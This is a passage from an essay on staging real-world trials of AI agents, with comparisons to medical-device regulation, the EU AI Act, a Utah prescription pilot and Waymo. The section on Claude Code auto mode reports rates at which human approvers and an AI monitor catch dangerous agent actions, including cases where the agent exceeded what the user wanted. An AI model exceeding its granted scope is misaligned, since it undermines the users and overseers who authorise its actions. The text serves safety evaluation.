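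In the Development stage, surgeons learn from a technique while they are still changing it. Hirst and colleagues cite a report by Diez del Val and colleagues on removing the oesophagus with a surgical robot. The report lists the patients in order, with blood loss, operating time and complications for each, and marks and explains every change of technique. It also explains why the team did not use the robot on some patients. Readers can therefore judge whether the results improved because the technique did or because the team began choosing easier cases. The office assistant's developers could keep a similar record of every version, every task and every invoice that they told the clerk to handle by hand.

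The Exploration stage can change what the main trial measures. Chen and colleagues followed women at 20 hospitals who chose between three treatments for fibroids (growths in the womb). Complications differed so much between treatments that a trial comparing them would have been pointless. Quality of life after six months was so similar that a trial would have needed an enormous number of patients to find a difference. How often the fibroids came back was still a useful question. An agent developer who goes directly from testing with one friendly firm to a large comparison may likewise spend months measuring the wrong outcome.

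IDEAL is voluntary, and few surgeons outside its circle follow it. Hirst and colleagues counted 552 papers that had cited its main publications by October 2017 but described its international use as limited. They also called for research on whether Exploration studies make later trials more likely to succeed, so claims about the framework's benefits still rest largely on expert judgement. They want surgeons to register all failed first attempts so that others don't repeat the harm, but they recognise that surgeons fear legal action and suggest protections like those for investigations of transport accidents. Agent developers have similar reasons not to disclose failed trials.

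### Versions for clinical AI

Several research teams have adapted these stages for AI that helps clinicians make decisions. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), who all worked for IBM, proposed phases numbered 0 to 4 in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*. In phase 0, developers study what users need and test the algorithm on existing data. In phase 1, which resembles finding the right dose of a drug, developers might, for example, choose the score at which a sepsis model raises an alarm and use simulated cases to check that staff understand it. In phase 2, the intended users try the system under controlled conditions in a medical setting. Phase 3 is a large trial, and phase 4 is monitoring after release.

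Park and colleagues want the phase 3 trial to compare clinicians who have the system with clinicians who don't. Comparing the software alone with clinicians would leave out how people use it, which mattered a great deal in the Oxford study of medical advice.

*Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes a different set of four phases, which Jacqueline You and colleagues published in 2025. In phase 1, the system must not influence care. It runs either on old records or in silent mode, where it processes live cases but clinicians and patients don't see its output. In phase 2, the hospital connects the system to its daily work and decides which staff will act on the results, but it usually keeps the output hidden until the system has proved accurate. In phase 3, the system is used more widely and compared with usual care, and in phase 4 it is monitored.

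*Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* uses a third scheme, SALIENT, which makes the silent trial a separate stage. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| What happens | Park and colleagues | You and colleagues | SALIENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on existing data | Phases 0 and 1 | Phase 1 | Stage 2 |
| Live cases with hidden output | No separate phase | Phases 1 and 2 | Stage 3 |
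| First use that can affect care | Phase 2 | Late phase 2 or phase 3 | Stage 4 |
| Large comparison | Phase 3 | Phase 3 | Stage 5 |

Phase 1 drug trials test the drug in people, but an AI system in phase 1 of either numbered scheme has not affected anyone's care. So a company that announces that its product has "passed phase 1" may mean only that the product did well on old records. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers also use inconsistent terms for silent trials and have no formal guidance on running them.

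A silent trial can't show how clinicians respond to the system's output, so the first live use needs its own study. The DECIDE-AI guideline, published in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), covers how to report one. It was developed with 151 experts from 18 countries and has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that apply to most studies. Researchers should state which version of the system they tested, how they chose and trained its users, how often people used it, when users disagreed with it, and how users' performance changed with practice. They should also report errors, the likely cause of each, and whether anyone could have corrected it. The guideline treats clinicians as study participants, along with patients, because a system may work well for an experienced doctor and badly for a new one.

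The experts disagreed about whether researchers may change the system during a study. A change can make the results of a large comparative trial impossible to interpret, but careful changes during an early study can help fit the system to its users before the design is fixed. DECIDE-AI therefore allows changes but asks researchers to report when and why they made each one, and what happened to the results afterwards.

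The DECIDE-AI guideline makes a comparison group optional, partly because a small study can rarely detect a difference in results. It also leaves out users' trust in the system. The experts thought trust affects how people use AI advice, but there was no accepted way to measure it. This omission is serious for an agent, whose users may gradually stop checking its work. The guideline covers only reporting, so a study can satisfy every item and still be badly designed.

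Two reviews from 2026 add rules that would suit an agent's gates. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, which concerns software that identifies structures during gallbladder surgery, proposes requiring stronger evidence the closer the software's output comes to an irreversible action. Labelling a recorded video would need less evidence than showing a surgeon where to cut, just as an agent would need less evidence to read invoices than to pay them. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* gives each pilot three possible outcomes: expand, revise or stop. Expansion requires evidence of safety, benefit and fit with the staff's work, and the team must specify that evidence in advance.

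### The route most devices take

Most devices never go through the full sequence. They reach US patients through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The FDA usually clears these devices without a clinical trial. That is often reasonable, because a small change to a simple device such as a thermometer doesn't require a trial with hundreds of patients.

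Small losses can add up when each new device is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose a device could be 2% worse than its predecessor and still count as equivalent. After ten generations, the newest device could be 18% worse than the original (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Agent developers run the same risk if they compare each version only with the one before it. They can avoid it by also comparing each version with a fixed version whose performance in real use they know.

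The ball and socket of DePuy's ASR hip implants were both metal, and as they rubbed together they shed debris that could damage the surrounding tissue. The model sold in the United States reached the market through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial. The joint registry for England and Wales found that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled the implants in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Hirst and colleagues give metal-on-metal hips as an example of a failure that registries can detect, but a registry detects it only after many people have received the device.

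The same route now brings most medical AI to market. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Only three trials measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

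These counts are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed trials that the summaries didn't mention. A device without a registered trial may also have gone through other tests, and the FDA does some monitoring that it doesn't publish. But even if the true number of trials were several times higher, most of these devices would still have reached patients without one. The article's claim that implants, unlike AI, can't come into use without proof of clinical benefit is wrong, because the ASR hip did.

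Abulibdeh and colleagues also cite an analysis by Lee and colleagues, who linked 6% of 950 AI devices to recalls. Nearly half of those recalls came within a year of clearance. A recall can mean a software fix and doesn't always follow an injury, so 6% is not a rate of harm. But the timing suggests that users were finding faults that a supervised trial might have found first.

Monitoring after release also has weaknesses. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine practice. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, another 2026 review, points out that existing frameworks don't specify when a warning sign should lead to a formal re-evaluation. Without such a rule, a hospital can watch a model get steadily worse without anyone being required to act.

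### Software that changes after approval

Until recently, the maker of medical software needed a new FDA review for each significant change. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with the product. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and release each one, and what results an update must achieve. The maker also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without another review. The maker can't release an update under the plan if it fails its test, and a change the plan doesn't cover may need a new application.

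The maker of a sepsis alarm, for instance, might plan to retrain it every year on recent patients. The plan could allow an update only if the updated alarm caught at least as many cases as the original, with no more false alarms, on records kept out of training. The maker couldn't use the plan to turn the alarm into a system that prescribes antibiotics, because that would be a different use. The law also limits the gradual decline that 510(k) comparisons can allow. Another company claiming equivalence to a product with such a plan must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later update.

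An agent developer could adopt the same approach voluntarily. Before the first trial, the office assistant's developers might write down that they can reword its messages after a short test, but that a new tool or a higher payment limit requires a new gate. Replacing the underlying model is the hardest case. The maker of a sepsis alarm retrains it for one purpose and can test for that, but a new language model may change how the assistant reads invoices, interprets the clerk's instructions and responds to fraud, all at once. The developers could still plan for the replacement if they repeat all the tests and have the clerk approve every payment again until the new version has its own track record.

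Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) argue in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* that testing a frozen model doesn't suit language models. A model's behaviour depends on what people type, even if nobody retrains it. Its results also depend on the interface and the users. Hospitals may also soon run many models that interact, which would make it impractical to test each one alone. They propose letting the system keep learning in use while the hospital continuously measures its results. Their precedent is the adaptive drug trial, in which researchers use the results so far to decide how to treat the next patients. They call the FDA's guidance on change control plans a step in the right direction.

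Rosenthal and colleagues would judge the whole system, including its users, by results such as patients' health, without requiring anyone to work out which part caused a change. This is practical when results are frequent and easy to measure, but it works poorly for rare disasters, because one version may be in use too briefly for its worst fault to show. They accept that the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits for systems that work without human supervision. An assistant that prepares payments for a clerk could perhaps keep learning while in use, but their concern about unsupervised systems applies to one that makes payments by itself.

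### How well the comparison fits agents

The FDA approves a heart valve for a stated use, so its maker knows what to test, whereas people can ask an office assistant for almost anything. Doctors can still use an approved device on other kinds of patient, and one purpose of the registries in IDEAL is to detect this "indication creep". Unlike valve makers, agent developers can limit unplanned uses by removing the tools those uses would need. If a trial is about paying approved invoices, the assistant doesn't need access to everyone's calendar or the ability to email strangers. The results then apply only to the restricted assistant, and each tool the developers restore creates a new use to test.

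A valve also stays the same throughout a pivotal trial, while an agent may change every few weeks. Under IDEAL and DECIDE-AI, the product can change early on but must be stable for the main comparison, a compromise that also works well for agents. Developers can run several short stages, each with one fixed version, and make changes between stages. They depend on the underlying model's supplier to keep the same version available. If the supplier replaces it during a stage, the developers should end that stage and restart the error count.

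The comparison is weakest on who approves the trial. A company that wants to test a valve needs approval from the FDA and each hospital's review board, and neither earns anything from selling the valve. An agent's developer can usually approve its own trial. Medicine has a similar gap, since Anbil and Khot note that US hospitals can use AI models built in-house without FDA certification. Park and colleagues recommend that developers ideally not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases. The firm that hosts the office assistant could do part of a review board's job, because it can refuse the trial and would bear some of the losses. But it may lack the expertise to question the evidence, and it doesn't represent the suppliers and clients who could also be harmed. Reviewers from outside the product team would help if they could block the trial, although a developer can overrule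 or replace its own reviewers, which a device company can't do with the FDA.

Testing is faster for agents than for medical devices. A valve trial may have to follow each patient for a year or more, while the office assistant might process 50 invoices in its first week. Its developers can run more stages and correct mistakes between them. Some errors still take time to appear, however many tasks the assistant completes. The firm may discover a duplicate payment only when it checks its accounts at the end of the month, and a wrong tax rate only at the end of the year. The length of a stage should therefore depend on how long serious errors take to appear, or on how soon somebody can check for them.

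Software faults also spread faster than device faults. Doctors implant a defective valve in one patient at a time, which gives them some chance to notice a pattern of failures and stop. A defective update to the assistant can reach every firm on the same morning, so developers need to limit how many firms receive it at once, even if the previous version had an excellent record.

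## How a first trial limits harm

A trial at a single firm limits how many people the office assistant can harm, but the developers also have to restrict what it is allowed to do. Before the trial starts, they need to settle who can stop the agent and who pays for its mistakes.

### Five steps of authority

An agent's authority can grow in five steps. The table sets them beside the readiness levels in *CAGE-1*.

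| Step | What the office assistant does | Closest readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Reads live mail and records what it would pay, while the clerk works as usual | None |
| Drafts only | Writes emails and payment details for the clerk to copy and send | Level 1, assisted |
| Action after approval | Prepares each payment and makes it once the clerk agrees | Level 2, supervised |
| Limited action alone | Pays small bills from known suppliers without asking | Level 3, controlled |
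| Wider action alone | Pays most bills without asking | Level 4, assured |

Silent mode gives the developers real invoices, including the blurred photographs and forwarded threads that the sandbox lacked. They can compare each payment the assistant would have made with the one the clerk made, and check the original documents when the two differ. The comparison fails on tasks with several steps. If the assistant would have asked a supplier for a missing invoice number, the supplier never gets the question, and the conversation continues from what the clerk wrote instead. Like silent trials in hospitals, silent mode also can't show how people respond to the output.

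Silent mode carries some risk. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes moving a security tool from replayed incidents to silent mode and then to limited live use. The paper warns that even a read-only tool can expose sensitive records or run up large computing bills. An office assistant in silent mode still reads everybody's mail, so the firm has to agree to that first.

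At the drafts step, the developers learn which drafts the clerk uses, changes or throws away, and can study the changes. But a clerk who copies bank details into a payment form has to look at them, and may stop looking once a single click does the same job. Careful checking at this step is therefore weak evidence that the clerk will check carefully at the next. The assistant also hasn't yet used the live banking system.

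Once the assistant can make payments that a clerk has approved, faults such as duplicate submissions can appear. Any count of wrong payments then measures the assistant and the clerk together, so the developers also need a record of what the clerk rejected.

Next, the assistant might pay bills under £100 without asking, if the firm has paid the supplier before and the bank details haven't changed. This gives the first direct evidence of how the assistant performs when nobody checks beforehand, and of how long the firm takes to discover a mistake. But even a perfect record on these bills is poor evidence of how the assistant would handle cases the limits exclude, such as a new supplier's first invoice for £20,000. The trial also reveals little about fraud, because fraudsters have little reason to attack an account that can lose only £100 at a time.

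Giving an agent wider authority exposes it to harder cases and, with enough use, reveals rarer errors. A year of good results is only partial evidence about the next year, because fraudsters change their methods and AI companies replace their models. Someone should therefore keep checking a random sample of completed payments.

### Small live tests and what they cannot undo

*CAGE-1* advises most firms to begin at Levels 1 and 2 and to require a formal evaluation before giving a high-risk agent more authority. It doesn't specify how many users or tasks to include when an agent moves up a level, and its worked cases are invented.

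*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out the evidence needed before an agent's changes to its own instructions, memory or tools become permanent. A changed version must first pass tests on fresh tasks. In the final stage, called a canary release, it handles only a small share of live work to limit exposure. Developers can also limit its users, tools, data and running time. The version must stay fixed during each stage, and it becomes permanent only if it meets criteria the developers set beforehand. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation but has not tried the framework on a working agent.

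Giving an agent a small share of live work limits the number of errors, but not the harm each one can do. One per cent of 10,000 payments is 100 payments, and any one of them could be ruinous if the agent has no spending limit. Lonkar therefore suggests that silent mode or approval may suit an agent that changes records or starts outside processes better than a small live test. It makes sense to combine these approaches by first choosing the agent's authority, then trying each increase on a small share of the work.

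If the live test goes badly, the developers can restore the previous version, but Lonkar points out that this cannot reverse what the agent did outside its own software. Suppose the new version paid a forged invoice and promised to pay a supplier by Friday. After the developers restore the old version, the forger still has the money and the supplier still expects payment, but the agent may have no record of the promise. The developers therefore need a log of outside effects and a planned repair for each kind, such as asking the bank to recall a payment or emailing a correction. Actions that cannot be repaired need stricter controls from the start.

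### How well people check an agent's requests

*CAGE-1* uses a finance agent to show how approval should work. An employee who may request payments but not approve them asks the agent to pay a known supplier $75,000, and company policy requires further approval above $50,000. The agent can prepare the payment, but other software holds it until an authorised person agrees, even if the agent doesn't ask for approval.

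Requiring human approval ensures that somebody clicks "approve", but not that they check anything. The best data on checking come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. For most of its history, it asked users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

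People also ask for fewer checks as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki, summarising Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it at least 750 times. Anthropic cautions that some experienced users may have been changing a default setting they disliked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, which is often easy to restore, but a payment may go through before anyone can stop it.

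For its August report, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The office assistant's clerk could reach 50 requests in the first week.

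The testers had less to lose than a clerk who handles an employer's money, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. Even so, a catch rate this low is a strong reason not to assume that a person who clicks "approve" has checked the action.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Let e be the share of proposed payments that are wrong and c the share of those that the clerk catches. If the clerk never rejects a correct payment,

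approval rate = 1 − e × c.

Suppose one firm's assistant gets 0.2% of payments wrong and its clerk catches every error, so the clerk approves 99.8% of payments. At a second firm, the assistant gets 2% wrong and the clerk catches a tenth of the errors, so the approval rate is also 99.8%. No wrong payments get through at the first firm, but at the second, 18 of every 1,000 payments the assistant proposes are wrong and get through.

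Developers can estimate the share of errors the clerk catches by planting wrong invoices among the requests and blocking their payment. If the clerk catches a tenth of the planted errors and rejects two of 1,000 real payments, the assistant probably made about 20 mistakes in those 1,000. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the planted errors should include convincing forgeries as well as obvious mistakes. The clerk should know that these tests happen, but not when.

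Some errors can't be seen in the request. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many agent failures show only in the full record of the agent's steps. If a request has the right supplier and amount, a clerk can't tell that the assistant took the bank details from a forged email four steps earlier. The request should therefore include the source of any changed details.

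Asking for approval less often, and for more at a time, may also help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans for whole tasks and 3% of requests for single actions. People often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figures don't measure how well they spot danger. But they suggest that a clerk might pay more attention to one daily list, with changed bank details at the top, than to 50 separate requests.

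### Monitors that do not depend on the user

In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative to manual approval, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic gives this monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

In the experiment with paid testers, the monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

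The monitor did slightly worse on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases from its staff's work in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and the monitor missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had given permission. A monitor for the office assistant might similarly read "sort out the overdue bills" as permission to pay a bill that the firm disputes.

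Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

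A monitor built on a similar model may miss some of the problems that the agent misses, so the office assistant's developers should add simple rules that don't rely on a model's judgement. For instance, the banking software could block payments to any account that the firm hasn't verified by phone.

### Stopping rules, incidents and compensation

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed before a trial, that ends or pauses it. Lonkar requires each live test to have an explicit stop condition and a person with explicit authority to stop it. Claude Code has a simple automatic rule that makes it go back to asking the user after the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

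For the office assistant, a single payment to an unverified account might end the trial. If the clerk has to correct more than 5% of payments in a week, the assistant might go back to only drafting payments. It should also pause when the clerk is on holiday or the monitor is offline, because the evidence for letting it act applies only when both are present. The developers should practise stopping it, including halfway through a payment.

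Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely during a trial. If each of 20 weekly checks uses new data and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Frequent checks can also lead to promoting the agent too early, because a developer who can promote it after any good week will probably get one eventually. Lonkar therefore calls for either statistical methods designed for repeated checks or fixed limits, such as a maximum number of wrong payments.

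These rules work only if somebody reports incidents. Clerks may keep quiet about a forged invoice they approved, so they need to know that the firm won't punish them for reporting it. Near misses belong in the reports too. If a clerk catches a forgery only because the supplier happened to ring that morning, the assistant has the same fault as if the firm had paid.

The developers should also agree in writing to repay losses, and work out beforehand how large the losses could be. If the assistant can make 20 payments a day of up to £100 each, and the firm checks its account daily, the firm can lose up to £2,000 before anyone notices. If the firm checks only after 20 working days, the limit is £40,000. The developers can insure against a sum like that or set it aside. They can't put a similar limit on the harm from leaked personal data, so the assistant should have access only to the data it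 needs for the trial.

### People who never agreed to the trial

The firm that hosts a trial can consent by signing a contract, but its clerks will find it hard to refuse when a manager asks them to test the agent. Clerks should at least be able to report problems directly to the developers, and the firm shouldn't use the trial's records of clerks' mistakes to judge their work.

Suppliers, clients and job applicants usually can't choose whether to deal with the assistant, because it emails them directly. The emails should at least say that an AI system wrote them, but telling people this isn't the same as getting their consent. A small supplier, for example, can hardly stop dealing with its largest customer because of the software that customer uses.

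The developers can restrict the assistant's messages to people who have agreed to receive them, which may be practical for a few dozen regular suppliers. For everyone else, a person can approve each message, and the message can include the phone number of someone with the power to correct mistakes. Outsiders should have the same right to compensation as the firm. During a trial, the assistant shouldn't send any message that could cause serious, irreversible harm, such as one telling an employee about a redundancy.

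### The EU's rules for real-world tests

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes many of these protections compulsory for some systems. Article 60 covers real-world tests run before a system goes on the market and outside the Act's official sandboxes. It applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and education. It would not normally apply to an assistant that only pays invoices, but it would if the assistant also ranked job applicants.

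The developer must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The developer must also register the test, have qualified people oversee it and protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A test can last six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and explaining why. The developer must report any serious incident and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test. The developer remains liable for any damage.

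Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is easy to meet when an agent only drafts, but hard when it acts alone. A recruiter can ignore a bad ranking, but if the agent has already emailed a rejection, the applicant may have accepted another job by the time the recruiter finds the mistake.

Under Article 61, participants must agree freely and in advance, after receiving clear information about the test's purpose, conditions and length. They must also know that they can refuse or leave without penalty, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The developer has to document their consent and give them a copy. Article 60 allows a narrow exception to the consent requirement for law enforcement. The Act defines the subjects of a test as the people who participate in it. That should cover applicants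 whom the agent ranks, but it is less clear that it covers a former employer whom the agent asks for a reference.

Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, but not these two articles. It also proposed extending Article 60 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Utah's prescription pilot

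In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. State and federal law would not ordinarily allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system asks about symptoms and side effects, checks for drug interactions, and recommends renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. It covers 191 common drugs and can't start new treatments or renew controlled substances.

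Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces doctors' review of prescription renewals in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

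Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 decisions for each class of drug, which would be a much larger test, but Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figure as the agreement. With 250 patients and 191 drugs, doctors may see only one or two cases of many drugs before the second phase begins.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, and sets how many patients the first phase needs. But it sets no pass marks, so it does not define what result would justify the second phase. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but no particular result would require it to.

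Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor considered renewal appropriate. That figure could not have been lower than 91%, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with the system.

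The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about an important symptom, the doctors might not have known. Utah seems to have recognised both weaknesses. According to the state's slides, it has started an independent evaluation and improved the requirements on health records. The slides also report that the AI and the doctors agreed as often as the doctors agreed with one another, and that the pilot had dropped one drug.

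Doctors considered 31% of the system's refusals to renew too cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more. This might help patients, but the existing results would then be from a more cautious version, so the count of 250 should start again.

Patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with AI, can ask for a doctor at any point and can complain directly to the state. They also keep their legal right to seek compensation. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the system and refer any of them to a doctor. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet, although outside testers had found ways hostile users might exploit the system.

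Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that every refill requires clinical judgement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the board's request to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good defence of the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's objection to later phases.

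Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026), published in October, still described the reduction in oversight as planned, and argued that the system doesn't necessarily prevent harm over time just because doctors agree with it. The agreement's 12-month term was due to end that month unless the state extended it, which it could do once, for up to a year.

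### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has added riders and types of road separately. It began carrying invited members of the public in Phoenix in 2017, with a safety driver at the wheel, and opened driverless rides there to everyone in 2020. It started driverless freeway rides much later, for employees in January 2024 and for the public in November 2025.

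On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

Waymo could withdraw from one kind of road without ending its whole service. The office assistant's developers could do the same by giving the assistant a separate permission for each kind of task. If it mishandled changes to bank details, they could revoke that permission and let it keep booking appointments.

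Waymo's published safety analyses have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A serious fault in an unusual situation, such as a freeway closure, may still not show up in that record because such situations account for a tiny share of the miles driven. Other drivers never agreed to share the road with Waymo's cars, but California could step in on their behalf. No regulator is watching the office assistant's trial on behalf of the suppliers it deals with, so the developers have to give someone outside the product team the power to stop the trial.

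## How many users and tasks a trial needs

Restricting an agent's authority limits the harm a trial can do, but the trial also has to be large enough for the developers to learn what they need to know. Fifteen clerks could be enough if the developers want to find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, but far too few if they want to show that a failure they already fear is rare.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares the two aims to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor repeats the manoeuvres a learner finds hard, whereas an examiner wants to see roughly ordinary driving. The number of faults testers find is a poor guide to how often a system will fail. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing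 a hundred of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose each user has a probability p of running into a certain fault. A user misses it with probability 1 − p, and if the users are independent of one another, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one user reveals the fault is therefore

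1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one user meets the fault | Chance that 5 users reveal it | Chance that 15 users reveal it | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | Over 99% | 9 |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 299 |

A trial with 15 clerks will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects a third of clerks, but it has only a slightly better than even chance of revealing one that affects one clerk in 20.

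Whether to add users or tasks depends on what causes the fault. If the office assistant fails only when a clerk writes dates in an unusual way, and one clerk in 20 does so, 15 clerks have a 54% chance of revealing the fault, however many tasks they each complete. If it instead submits one payment in 1,000 twice, whoever is using it, 15 clerks who make 50 payments each have a 53% chance of revealing the fault. In that case, extra payments by the same clerks help as much as the same number of payments by new clerks.

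### The five-user rule

Software designers often say that five test users are enough. The rule goes back to Nielsen and Landauer (1993). *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* fitted the formula to eleven studies of interfaces such as word processors and telephone banking. Some studies had users try the system, and others had evaluators inspect it. On average, one person had a 31% chance of finding a given problem, which gives the 84% in the table. Nielsen later popularised the rule in a column called "Why you only need to test with 5 users".

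The original paper is more cautious. The chance that one person would reveal a given problem ranged from 12% to 58% across the eleven studies. The lowest figure came from an integrated office system, which was the system most like the office assistant. At 12%, five users would reveal a problem only 47% of the time. Fifteen people tested that system and found 145 problems, but 76 of these were each found by only one person, which suggests that more users would have found more problems. For a medium-sized project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that about 16 evaluations would be worth their cost, although the ratio of benefit to cost was highest at four.

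An average can also hide important faults that affect few users. If half of an agent's faults each affect 57% of users and the other half each affect 5%, the average is still 31%. Five users would find nearly all the common faults but less than a quarter of the rare ones, or 61% of all the faults.

Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested the five-user rule by having 60 people use the same software and then drawing random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%, so a developer who tests with five people can't tell whether the set was a lucky one. Every set of 20 found at least 95%. These percentages include only the problems that came up in the study, and a problem that affects 1% of users has a 55% chance of not affecting any of the 60 people.

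Defenders of small tests reply that the five-user guideline is meant for repeated rounds of testing. Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, describes it as finding most of the problems with five users, fixing them and testing again. This is a sensible way to improve the office assistant before its trial, but it is less useful at a gate, where the developers need to know what the last round missed.

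The FDA relies on Faulkner's data for its minimum of 15 participants per distinct user group in a human factors test. Random sets of 15 users found at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average. For the office assistant, the minimum would mean 15 accounts clerks and 15 business owners. The agency accepts that the formula's assumptions don't hold in practice, since people differ in how likely they are to run into a problem. It also says these tests are not meant to measure how often errors occur. According to a presentation at the US National Academies, a study with enough statistical power would need hundreds or thousands of participants.

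Developers can use early results to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one clerk finds ten faults on average, and a pair of clerks finds 18 different faults between them. Nielsen and Landauer's method estimates p, the share of all faults that one clerk finds, as 2 − 18/10, or 0.2, and the total number of faults as 10/0.2, or 50. Their estimates varied widely with two or three people and became reasonably tight with about six. The method can't count faults that leave no visible sign, because a user has to run into a problem and an observer has to recognise it. If developers recognise a fault only half the time it occurs, they need 119 clerks instead of 59 for a 95% chance of finding one that affects 5% of clerks.

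### The rule of three

For unauthorised payments, the developers already know what they fear and want to know how often it could happen. Suppose the true rate is q per task. The chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, the same expression as before, but now the developers know n and want the value of q at which a clean run becomes implausible. The usual threshold is 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

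q ≈ 3/n

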